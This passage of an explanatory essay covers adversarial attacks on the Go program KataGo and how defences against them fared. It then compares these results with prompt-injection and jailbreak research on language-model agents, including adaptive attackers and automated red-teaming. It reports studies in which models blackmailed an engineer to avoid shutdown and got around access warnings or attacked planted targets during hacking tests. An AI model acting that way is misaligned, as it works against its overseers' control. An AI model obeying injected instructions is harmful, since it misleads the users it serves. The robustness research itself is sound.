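The December 2023 network had received over three times as much adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against it. The first, called the continuous attacker, started from the May 2023 attacker and trained for another 1,098 GPU-days against KataGo networks, moving to newer ones as the developers released them. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

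The second attacker started from a much earlier version of the original, saved before it had learned to use rings, to encourage it to explore. It found the gift attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against KataGo playing with 512 visits, well above the 64 at which this network becomes superhuman.

In one of the games on the team's page *Positional adversarial training*, the attack looks ordinary at first. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It makes its first pointless gift at move 206, when this does no harm, and keeps repeating the mistake. A gift at move 344 brings a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 decides the game, which KataGo loses by 10.5 points.

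In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. KataGo learned to resist the continuous attacker faster than it had learned to resist the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 attacker further, this time against the new network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They call it the big attacker because its rings are larger and more elongated than the original ones.

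The table shows the whole sequence. Its last column compares the total computation used to produce each attacker, including the earlier attackers it was developed from, with the total used to produce the KataGo network it attacked.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
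| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Wang's team put the original attacker's share at 14.0%. Tseng and colleagues get 10% because they use a higher estimate for KataGo.)

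The win rates depend on the attacker as well as on KataGo's defence, and some attackers were luckier than others, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't show that the defence was getting worse. The big attacker also beats the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits it wins 35% of games, compared with 27% for the continuous attacker, which was trained specifically against that network. The network was therefore more exploitable than the continuous attacker's results had suggested. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous attacker had settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

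The shares of compute also overstate how much computation the next attack needs, because anyone who already has an attacker can start from it, as Tseng and colleagues did. The 293 GPU-days they added for the big attacker are 0.7% of the computation used to train the network it beat.

### Can people still do it?

Pelrine, who had learned the original attack from game records, also learned the new ones, with mixed success. The gift attack worked for him only against KataGo without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. For the attack to work, KataGo has to search the area enough to rate taking the gift highly, but not enough to reach what follows. Getting that balance right requires controlling how KataGo values moves all over the board, which is hard for a person.

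Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He won by disguising his attack on the ring. His decisive move threatened to cut off and capture the tail of KataGo's group, which would have been a natural move even for a player with no interest in the ring. KataGo gave up the tail and still had one chance to save the ring, but played elsewhere.

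Imitating the big attacker was much easier. Pelrine beat the same network on his third try, when it had 4,096 visits. So the defence made one version of the attack quite difficult for a strong amateur but left another easy.

People can still easily defend against any of these attacks. In the ring attacks, the player can capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Against the gift attack, the player only needs to keep the two stones.

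### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this step in their second defence, called iterated adversarial training. They began with the undefended KataGo of 2022 and the original attacker, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. Freeze the latest attacker and train the defender until its win rate against that attacker stops improving.
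2. Freeze the new defender and train the attacker until it wins most games at a chosen level of search, or until it has used up its compute budget.

During the first step, the defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. That 18% is over 200 times the share of ring games that KataGo's developers started with. The researchers accepted some loss of ordinary strength to gain robustness, but they still needed self-play to keep the defender from forgetting how to play Go.

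They chose the 18% after trying different mixtures of training data. When ring games supplied 20% of the data or more, the defender often became much weaker at ordinary Go. At 5% or less, it learned to resist the attacker more slowly. They settled on 10%. The defender learns only from its own moves in games against the attacker, but from both sides' moves in self-play, so each self-play game supplies twice as much policy data. With 18 attack games for every 82 self-play games, the attack games' share of the data is

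18 / (18 + 2 × 82) ≈ 10%.

The researchers played every attacker against every defender to see how the two sides had developed. With 16 or more visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. With 256 visits, defenders quickly reached win rates above 95% but rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play terrible Go. With very little search, defenders remained easy to beat throughout.

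The attackers improved in the same way. Each could usually beat all the earlier defenders and, at least at low visit counts, the defender it had trained against. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their own defenders once these had 16 visits or more. The ninth attacker beat all three of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits, so the weaker attackers had probably got stuck during training rather than faced especially robust defenders.

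The defenders kept their resistance to old attacks because games from every earlier round stayed in their training data, an unplanned result of how much past data KataGo's training keeps. Yet each new attacker found another kind of ring. The first put a small living group inside the ring, the second a very large group, and the seventh and eighth used ko fights. The ninth placed four stones in a diamond and let the defender build a square around them. A person who can handle one of these rings can almost certainly handle them all, but the defenders had to learn each kind separately.

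### Testing the final defender

The last defender had never trained against the ninth attacker, so that attacker is a fair test. The attacker won 59% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits and 42% when it had 65,536. The attacker had trained only against a defender with up to 512 visits, so its attack still worked against more than 100 times as much search.

In a second test, Tseng and colleagues checked whether the defender could resist an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They took the early version of the original attacker that had produced the gift attack and trained it directly against the final defender. It still learned to use rings. Its rings include bamboo joints, and it leaves many of its own stones where the defender could capture them immediately. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, the defender's decisive mistake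 is often to connect a joint that the attacker threatens to split. This looks like good technique, but it uses up the ring's own liberties.

This attacker, called the atari attacker after the Go term for a stone that can be captured on the next move, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It had used less than 5% of the defender's compute. A third attacker, which started from the finished version of the original attacker and opens its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

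The attackers searched slightly more than the defender in these tests, with 600 visits against 512, but this doesn't explain their wins. The two attackers and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of their games when the researchers cut them to 64 visits each, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

The ninth attacker shows that successful attacks exist at high visit counts, so the atari attacker's failure to find one does not establish that the defence works against fresh attackers once the defender searches enough. With more training, the atari attacker might have found a successful attack or stayed stuck. The original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. Nobody can yet predict such a jump from an attacker's training curve.

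The two defences also share some weaknesses. Without further training, the ninth attacker won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, even though that network had learned from a different set of rings and had a newer design.

The final defender lost a modest amount of strength in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo weaker than the KataGo it started from, which won 66% of their games. It was still far stronger than any human.

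### What attacks and defences cost

The next table gives each round's computation in GPU-days and the highest number of visits the defender had while the attacker trained against it.

| Round | Training the defender | Training the attacker | Defender's highest visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
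| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. A defender that already plays superhuman Go can learn to handle a known attack in a few dozen GPU-days, but finding the next attack takes hundreds. Training a robust program requires both steps.

The exact ratio depends on the researchers' decisions during training. They stopped several attackers early to save compute, and they think they wasted 420 GPU-days in the fourth round on a poor sequence of practice opponents. At one point in its training, the gift attacker was prolonging 59% of its games to the move limit, apparently because the scoring there could favour it. The researchers had to count such games as losses, and then as worse than losses, before the attacker stopped prolonging them.

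Even so, the table suggests that attacks came to require more compute. The attacker took 238 GPU-days to reach a defender with 1,024 visits in the first round, and 1,005 GPU-days to reach one with only 512 visits in the ninth. Part of the difference comes from a change in the fourth round that made the defenders play more strongly during training, so the comparison isn't exact.

*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, also says that attacks on the defended programs take more compute than attacks on the undefended KataGo. This is more true of attacks that still work against heavy search than of those that don't. The atari attacker was winning over 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit an undefended KataGo.

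Attacks became less varied and required more compute. The original attacker won with many different arrangements of stones, while the continuous attacker nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had blocked most other ways to win, though the big attacker later found one that was simpler and more effective.

Adversarial training gives partial protection. It stops people who copy a published attack, and even retrained attackers win less often against a defended program that searches heavily. But by the researchers' measure of inference-compute robustness, the defended programs still do badly against the strongest attackers.

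Tseng and colleagues see some hope in how little compute it takes to defend against a known attack. A program trained against enough attacks might finally learn the general rule about rings, but this would require a way to find attacks with much less compute. One possibility is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker disturbs the network's internal activations directly instead of finding a sequence of moves that produces the same mistake. The defender could also keep learning while it is under attack. All the attackers described here trained against a frozen opponent, and one that keeps learning might be much harder to exploit.

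### Training against a population

Adversarial training adds attacks to ordinary self-play. A more ambitious approach is to change self-play so that it finds these attacks on its own. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that keep a population of opponents with different styles, as DeepMind did for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

The best-known general method is PSRO, short for policy-space response oracles. It keeps a growing set of strategies and repeats the following steps:

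1. Play the strategies against each other and record the results.
2. Work out the best mixture of them, meaning the one that does best against its worst opponent within the set.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture, and add it to the set.

Suppose the set for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the set. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the set, the best mixture is a third of each. No response can beat this, so the process stops. A learner that trained only against its latest opponent would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

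Iterated adversarial training roughly resembles policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It trains one defender against one new attacker at a time and keeps older attacks only as stored games. PSRO would keep the old attackers themselves and choose how much weight to give each, which might produce a more varied set of attacks.

But the third step of PSRO is the same task that took so much compute in Tseng and colleagues' defence. Training their attackers took an average of 568 GPU-days per round. At that rate, a population of 100 would need about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. A population of three strategies is enough for rock-paper-scissors, but nobody knows how many would be enough for Go.

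In related work, Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, develops a method that trains an exploiter alongside the main player, and applies it to small artificial games and a two-player video game.

### Keeping self-play from going in circles

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses a different remedy. In some games, plain self-play keeps circling around the best strategy without settling on it, as a learner does in rock-paper-scissors when it always moves towards whatever beats its current play. DeepNash's training method, called R-NaD, slows these swings with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. In simplified form, the network minimises

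L = L_game + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

L_game is the usual loss from playing the game, π is the current policy, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current policy is from the reference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As the program improves, R-NaD periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy.

Tseng and colleagues point out that the method worked in Stratego, whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Go's size alone therefore doesn't rule out the method.

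In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) tested this kind of training on smaller board games. As in the Go attacks, Savcı froze each trained player and trained a new attacker to beat it. One of the methods, GARIP, replaces R-NaD's occasional copies with a running average of past policies. The table shows the new attacker's win rate, averaged over eight training runs; lower is better for the frozen player.

| Game | Plain self-play | R-NaD | GARIP |
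|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi (3 by 4 board) | 25% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex (11 by 11 board) | 93% | 89% | 92% |

The penalty helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello. It did harm in Animal Shogi, which Savcı attributes to plain self-play not going in circles there. As training continued, the plain player became steadily harder to exploit, and it beat the other players in direct games. No method produced a robust player in Hex. Savcı's explanation is that the learning program was too weak for the game, even with ten times as much training.

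The penalty can also backfire when the reference falls too far behind. If R-NaD copies the policy every 200 updates, the reference is about 100 updates old on average but nearly 200 just before each copy. A running average can stay about 100 updates old all the time. In a simple coin-collecting game, 10 of 40 runs with the copied reference ended in easily exploitable play, compared with none of 40 with the running average. Across all the settings Savcı tried, though, the two methods failed at similar rates, so neither is clearly more robust. Copying the policy more often is a practical way to keep the reference from falling too far behind.

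These results are only weak evidence about Go. The players had no search, and the attackers trained briefly, so the attackers' win rates are lower bounds on how exploitable the players were. Testing on small boards can also hide the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that their attacks on Go programs worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and that the atari attack worked only from 15 by 15. KataGo plays too well on smaller boards for the attacks to succeed.

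Another reason to doubt that the penalty would fix KataGo's weakness is that it is meant for programs that keep changing their strategy without improving, whereas KataGo's weakness with rings lasted through most of its training. Keeping a policy close to its past versions would not make endangered rings appear more often in its games. Training a population that includes dedicated attackers seems more promising, if anyone has the resources to do it.

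Of these approaches, only the two kinds of adversarial training and the change to a transformer appear to have published tests on strong programs for full-size Go. Population training, PSRO and R-NaD appear to have none.

### KataGo since 2024

Tseng and colleagues published their study at the AAAI conference in April 2025, but the newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month. The researchers did not test these because they would have had to adapt their attack software to a new version of KataGo.

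KataGo's developers added another very strong large network in April 2026 and moved self-play to transformers in August. The latest transformer's name lists about 6.5 billion training positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the network that the big attacker beat. The project's public updates report gains in strength and speed but no tests against trained attackers, and there seems to be no published attack on any of these newer networks.

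The lack of reported attacks on current networks is weak evidence of safety, since the original weakness also went unexploited for years. In every published attempt from 2023 and 2024 to retrain an attacker against a newer KataGo, the attacker won often after about 300 to 1,700 GPU-days of further training. Repeating the experiment on a current network would show whether more ring positions, larger networks or attention have changed this result.

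## Do language-model agents and other learned planners fail in the same way?

Many language models now work as agents that browse the web, write code and send email. Part of their planning is amortized, as it is in a Go network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In a simple version of this method, the model attempts the same problem several times, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the chains of thought behind the good answers more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of each successful chain with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each failed one with a weight of 0.25. Reasoning that at first appeared in one attempt out of four can become the model's usual first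 try.

AlphaZero's network learns from its search in a similar way. But that search applies the exact rules of the game, whereas a language model writes its own chain of thought and can make mistakes in it.

### Planning inside a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that, when writing rhyming poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before starting a line instead of looking for one at the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began. Changing such features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. However, the researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems.

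As with Leela, finding a future word inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping in the activations from another poem changes the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future output perfectly, although the task needs no planning. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to write the word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

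Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so choosing "an" over "a" depended on a word it hadn't written yet. Only the largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, models that had chosen "an" became less likely to do so. Making the same features five times stronger helped models that had failed.

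That task requires looking only one word ahead. For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets and changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% success in ordinary rhyming. Although the model carried the new rhyme forward, the words it wrote beforehand made that rhyme no easier to reach, and even at this size it rarely planned several tokens ahead.

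Researchers disagree about whether smaller models plan rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planned rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models on 8,640 lines and found that changing features at the line break did not affect the rhyme, but making the same changes just before the rhyming word did. The paper suggests that this kind of planning appears between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but acknowledges that its tools could miss a plan stored in a more distributed form.

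A model's planning depends on its task as well as its size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and on finding paths. The model's early computation was related mainly to the next few tokens in the grammar task, but stayed related to steps much further ahead in path-finding. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, without a general mechanism. Leela's look-ahead also depends on the type of position, and the Sokoban network planned only as far as its training levels required.

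The evidence for this parallel comes from experiments on the internals of both kinds of network, but the open language models studied are far smaller than those now used as agents. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan. In ordinary training, the model is always given the correct next word, so it never has to continue a sentence that it has set up badly itself.

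### Does more thinking help?

Extra search only partly protects KataGo from the cyclic attack. For language models, the nearest equivalent of search visits is inference-time compute, the computation a model spends thinking before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both this compute and the attacker's resources in tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks tested.

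In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. In another, it answered questions from a web page where an attacker had hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero when the model reasoned for long enough. The rate sometimes rose first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

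More thinking didn't help when the rule was unclear. In one test, an attacking program had up to 25 attempts to reword a request for harmful information, and it usually succeeded within the first few, however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this largely to the scoring, which could count an answer as a success for the attacker even if it didn't break the model's rules, because much of the information has both harmless and harmful uses.

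The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of thinking | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
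| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, which is a real improvement, but an attacker who can try 23 times still has a good chance of success.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Tong Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. When they raised the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. More thinking made little difference on openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

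They also found a way in which longer thinking can do harm. If the attacker can see the chain of thought, every extra token is another chance for it to reveal something. Suppose each token carries at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that a chain of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens. In the experiments, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's chains of thought that stayed free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. A model can mention an injected instruction without obeying it, so the danger is greatest when the reasoning contains secrets or when the model can use tools while it thinks.

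Newer results on harmful requests are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% with low reasoning effort to 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high effort. Reasoning helps in this case because the model has to put the parts together to see the request's aim.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found much less benefit from thinking in four open models. The study cut off each chain of thought at five points, from 20% to 100% of its length, and measured how often the model then refused. Most of the thinking left the decision unchanged and mainly justified it. Thinking did not consistently make any model better at both resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Three models tended to comply too readily, and the fourth to refuse too much.

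A language model that justifies its first decision resembles a search that spends nearly all its visits on the policy network's top-ranked move. This is only an analogy, because a chain of thought isn't a tree search and nobody has shown that the two stay with their first choice for the same reason.

In both language models and Go programs, the benefit of extra inference-time compute also depends on training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this compute adds the most robustness to models that training has already made fairly robust. In Go, more search protected one adversarially trained program well against a new attacker but helped the undefended KataGo much less. However, other attackers beat defended Go programs even when those programs searched heavily.

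### Do defences survive attackers who adapt?

Both defended Go programs stopped the attacks they had trained on and lost to new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a comparable test on 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but their tests used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little compute.

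Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated attackers proposed an attack, tested it and used the result to improve the next one. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Three of the defences involved training the model on examples of attacks, so they are the closest match to KataGo's added ring positions. The adapted attacks succeeded against these three 96% to 100% of the time.

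People were even better than the programs at finding attacks. More than 500 competition participants collectively succeeded on every task in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search. In Go, by contrast, a person learned the cyclic attack by studying a program's games.

Tseng and colleagues measured how much compute an attack needs, as a share of the victim's training compute. Nasr and colleagues instead tested whether a defence could be broken at all, so they deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute. Their results therefore don't show whether the defences increased the compute an attack needs. They do note that filters that detect suspicious text can still stop less skilled attackers.

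Since then, OpenAI has used a method much closer to iterated adversarial training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play against a varied set of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for making a defender fail. The defenders earned rewards for resisting and still completing their original task, because a model can resist every injection by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training.

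In scenarios it had not trained on, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After testing its attacks on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

After the adversarial training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. However, the same attacker had supplied the training examples, and the defended Go programs also did well against attackers they had trained on.

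Results from tests with other attackers are less favourable, although rates have fallen quickly. The table combines results from 2026. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards. The other two rows show the results OpenAI reports for its own models on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
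|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
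| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

The settings and attacks differ, so the table is not a ranking of the companies' models. The results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was easy to mislead when it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

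The number of attempts matters just as much. On OpenAI's own test of injections in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% before. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of success after about 330. Real attempts aren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have succeeded within 20 attempts 98% of the time, yet more than a fifth of the cases withstood 200 attempts. Some situations are evidently much easier to exploit than others, and an average doesn't show which ones, just as KataGo's Elo rating doesn't show its weakness with rings.

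### Does targeted training generalize?

KataGo had to learn each kind of ring separately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models also learn particular cases instead of a general rule. An earlier Anthropic study had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training older Claude models to stop doing this.

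Training directly on cases like the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Other kinds of training generalised better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

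The first result closely resembles what happened in Go, and both were measured, but a fictional dilemma doesn't adapt to the model's weaknesses as a trained attacker does. The second result has no counterpart in Go so far. KataGo learns from positions and results, so nobody can explain to it why a ring is in danger. This could matter because, as David Wu remarked, people usually understand an unusual living group once someone explains it. A language model can learn from text that gives the reason for a rule, though Kutasov and colleagues didn't show that this would stop a determined attacker.

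GPT-6 Astra provides further evidence that training can carry over to unfamiliar cases, but only partly. Its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across many tasks. To test it on an unfamiliar case, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets in the surrounding test system that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra attacked them in none. In another test, which OpenAI built after Astra's training, the models met warnings such as a denial of access. Astra still tried to get around the warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

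### Driving planners and hostile traffic

A learned driving planner chooses a car's path from the positions and speeds of the traffic around it. Researchers can test one in simulation with traffic designed to make it crash. Typically, a program takes a recorded traffic scene, changes the path of one vehicle near the car, simulates the planner's response, and keeps the changes that bring the car and that vehicle closest to a collision.

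In an adversarial driving test, the other vehicle must follow a path that a real one could drive, just as an attacker in Go must play legal moves. The test also needs a standard like the human standard of robustness in Go, because a crash that no driver could have avoided doesn't show a fault in the planner. A collision alone also doesn't show whether the planner failed to predict the other vehicle's path or predicted it correctly and misjudged the gap. Adversarial driving tests resemble Go attacks in design, but this similarity isn't evidence that the planners fail for the same reason. Driving also differs from Go in that most drivers are trying to avoid a collision, while a Go opponent is always trying to win.

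### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

The best-supported parallel is that new attacks often beat defences trained on earlier attacks. Researchers have measured this directly in both fields, and have also found that extra computation helps much more against some attacks than others. The idea that the failures have similar causes is still only an analogy. KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones is safe, whereas a prompt injection usually works because the model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Zaremba and colleagues list the ability to tell instructions from data as a condition for safe behaviour, and say that their results on thinking time don't address it. None of these attack studies traced a successful attack to a failure of internal planning.

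Attackers can try a far wider range of inputs on a language model than on a Go program. A Go program receives a board of 361 points and a short list of legal moves, while a language model can receive almost any text, image or web page. Failure is also harder to define for a language model. The rules of Go determine who won and whether KataGo's ring of stones was captured, but people can disagree about whether a language model's answer was harmful.

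KataGo also has a single opponent, whose gain is always its loss. A language-model agent works mostly for people who want its help and only occasionally meets an attacker, who may be anyone, so it can't treat all unusual input as hostile without becoming useless. Someone attacking an agent often needs to succeed only once in many attempts, while a Go attacker that wins one game in a hundred has achieved little.

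Finally, the Go attackers trained for hundreds of GPU-days against a frozen network, whereas companies change their language models often. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers to find weaknesses in a browsing agent and fixing them before criminals exploit them. By July 2026, OpenAI had spent six months training each new model against a stronger attacker than the last. Such updates can make an attack obsolete before anyone has perfected it. They offer less protection against a general attack method that works across versions, and none to open models that people have already downloaded and still run unchanged.

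## What follows for relying on learned planning where mistakes are costly?

Go programs and language-model agents probably fail for different reasons, but the warning that Tseng and colleagues draw from Go doesn't depend on the causes being the same.

### The argument from Go

Their argument in Tseng and colleagues' study of defended Go programs runs as follows:

1. Go programs play far better than any human on average.
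2. An attacker has few options, because each turn offers a limited list of legal moves, and the rules decide who has won.
3. Go is a contest, so resisting an opponent is part of playing well. In some other tasks, such as recognizing images, training a network to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.
4. The defenders knew what to defend against. People can recognize the cyclic attack and teach a novice to stop it.
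5. Even so, newly trained attackers beat every defence the researchers tested.
6. Most real uses of AI lack some of these advantages, so robustness will probably be harder to achieve there.

The conclusion follows only if Go is the easier case in the ways that matter, and in some ways it isn't. Many agents can undo an action or ask for help, which a Go player can't do. KataGo also has to learn about rings from examples alone, while a language model can read an explanation. Wang and colleagues grant that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest testing this by attacking strong programs in other games.

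The argument refutes the assumption that superhuman average performance and a few simple defences will be enough. Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, went further in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024, saying that if researchers can't solve the problem in Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks in ChatGPT. That now looks too pessimistic about defences, since attacks on some language models succeed far less often than they did, although many still work.

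### Was the test fair?

The Go attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo that they could query without limit. The cyclic attacker played about a million games and the pass attacker about 92,000, and both also ran KataGo's network on hypothetical positions. A company that keeps its planner private could notice or refuse that much traffic, but open systems lack this protection because anyone can run them at home. Privacy also gives only partial protection, because an attack developed against one system can work on another. People have used the cyclic attack against FineArt, for example, whose network is private.

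The Go programs fail Tseng and colleagues' test of human robustness, which is a fairer standard than perfection because people have blind spots too. They fail it because amateurs can defend against these attacks virtually every time. Replacing a person with a planner therefore introduces new failures, even if the planner makes fewer mistakes overall. Every copy of a network also has the same blind spots, whereas people's blind spots vary. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

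An operator can also patch a deployed system and monitor it for signs of failure. Patching works well against a known attack, but the first failures happen before the patch, so it suits tasks where a single failure does little harm. For monitoring, the planner's own confidence may not provide a warning. During a cyclic attack, KataGo's confidence usually stays high until it is too late. A useful monitor would need information that the planner lacks or does not use.

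Many tasks have no determined opponent. When nobody gains from a failure, the ordinary error rate is the right thing to measure, and focusing on attacks may be a distraction. An operator can judge whether it is by estimating a few quantities.

### A blunder rate of 0.01%

A planner that handles 10,000 tasks a day and blunders in 0.01% of them makes about one blunder a day. Testers can check this rate by sampling. If a planner completes 30,000 randomly chosen tasks without a blunder, they can be 95% confident that its blunder rate is below 0.01%.

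Now suppose someone discovers how to cause the blunder at will. The planner hasn't changed, but it fails in every task that this person controls. Let p be the ordinary blunder rate, q the share of tasks that come from attackers, and s the share of attacks that succeed. The overall rate is

r = (1 − q)p + qs.

If attackers supply ten of the day's 10,000 tasks and always succeed, then q = 0.001, s = 1 and r is about 0.11%. The planner now blunders about 11 times a day, though its blunder rate in a test on ordinary tasks would still be 0.01%. Halving that rate would reduce the daily total only to about 10.5.

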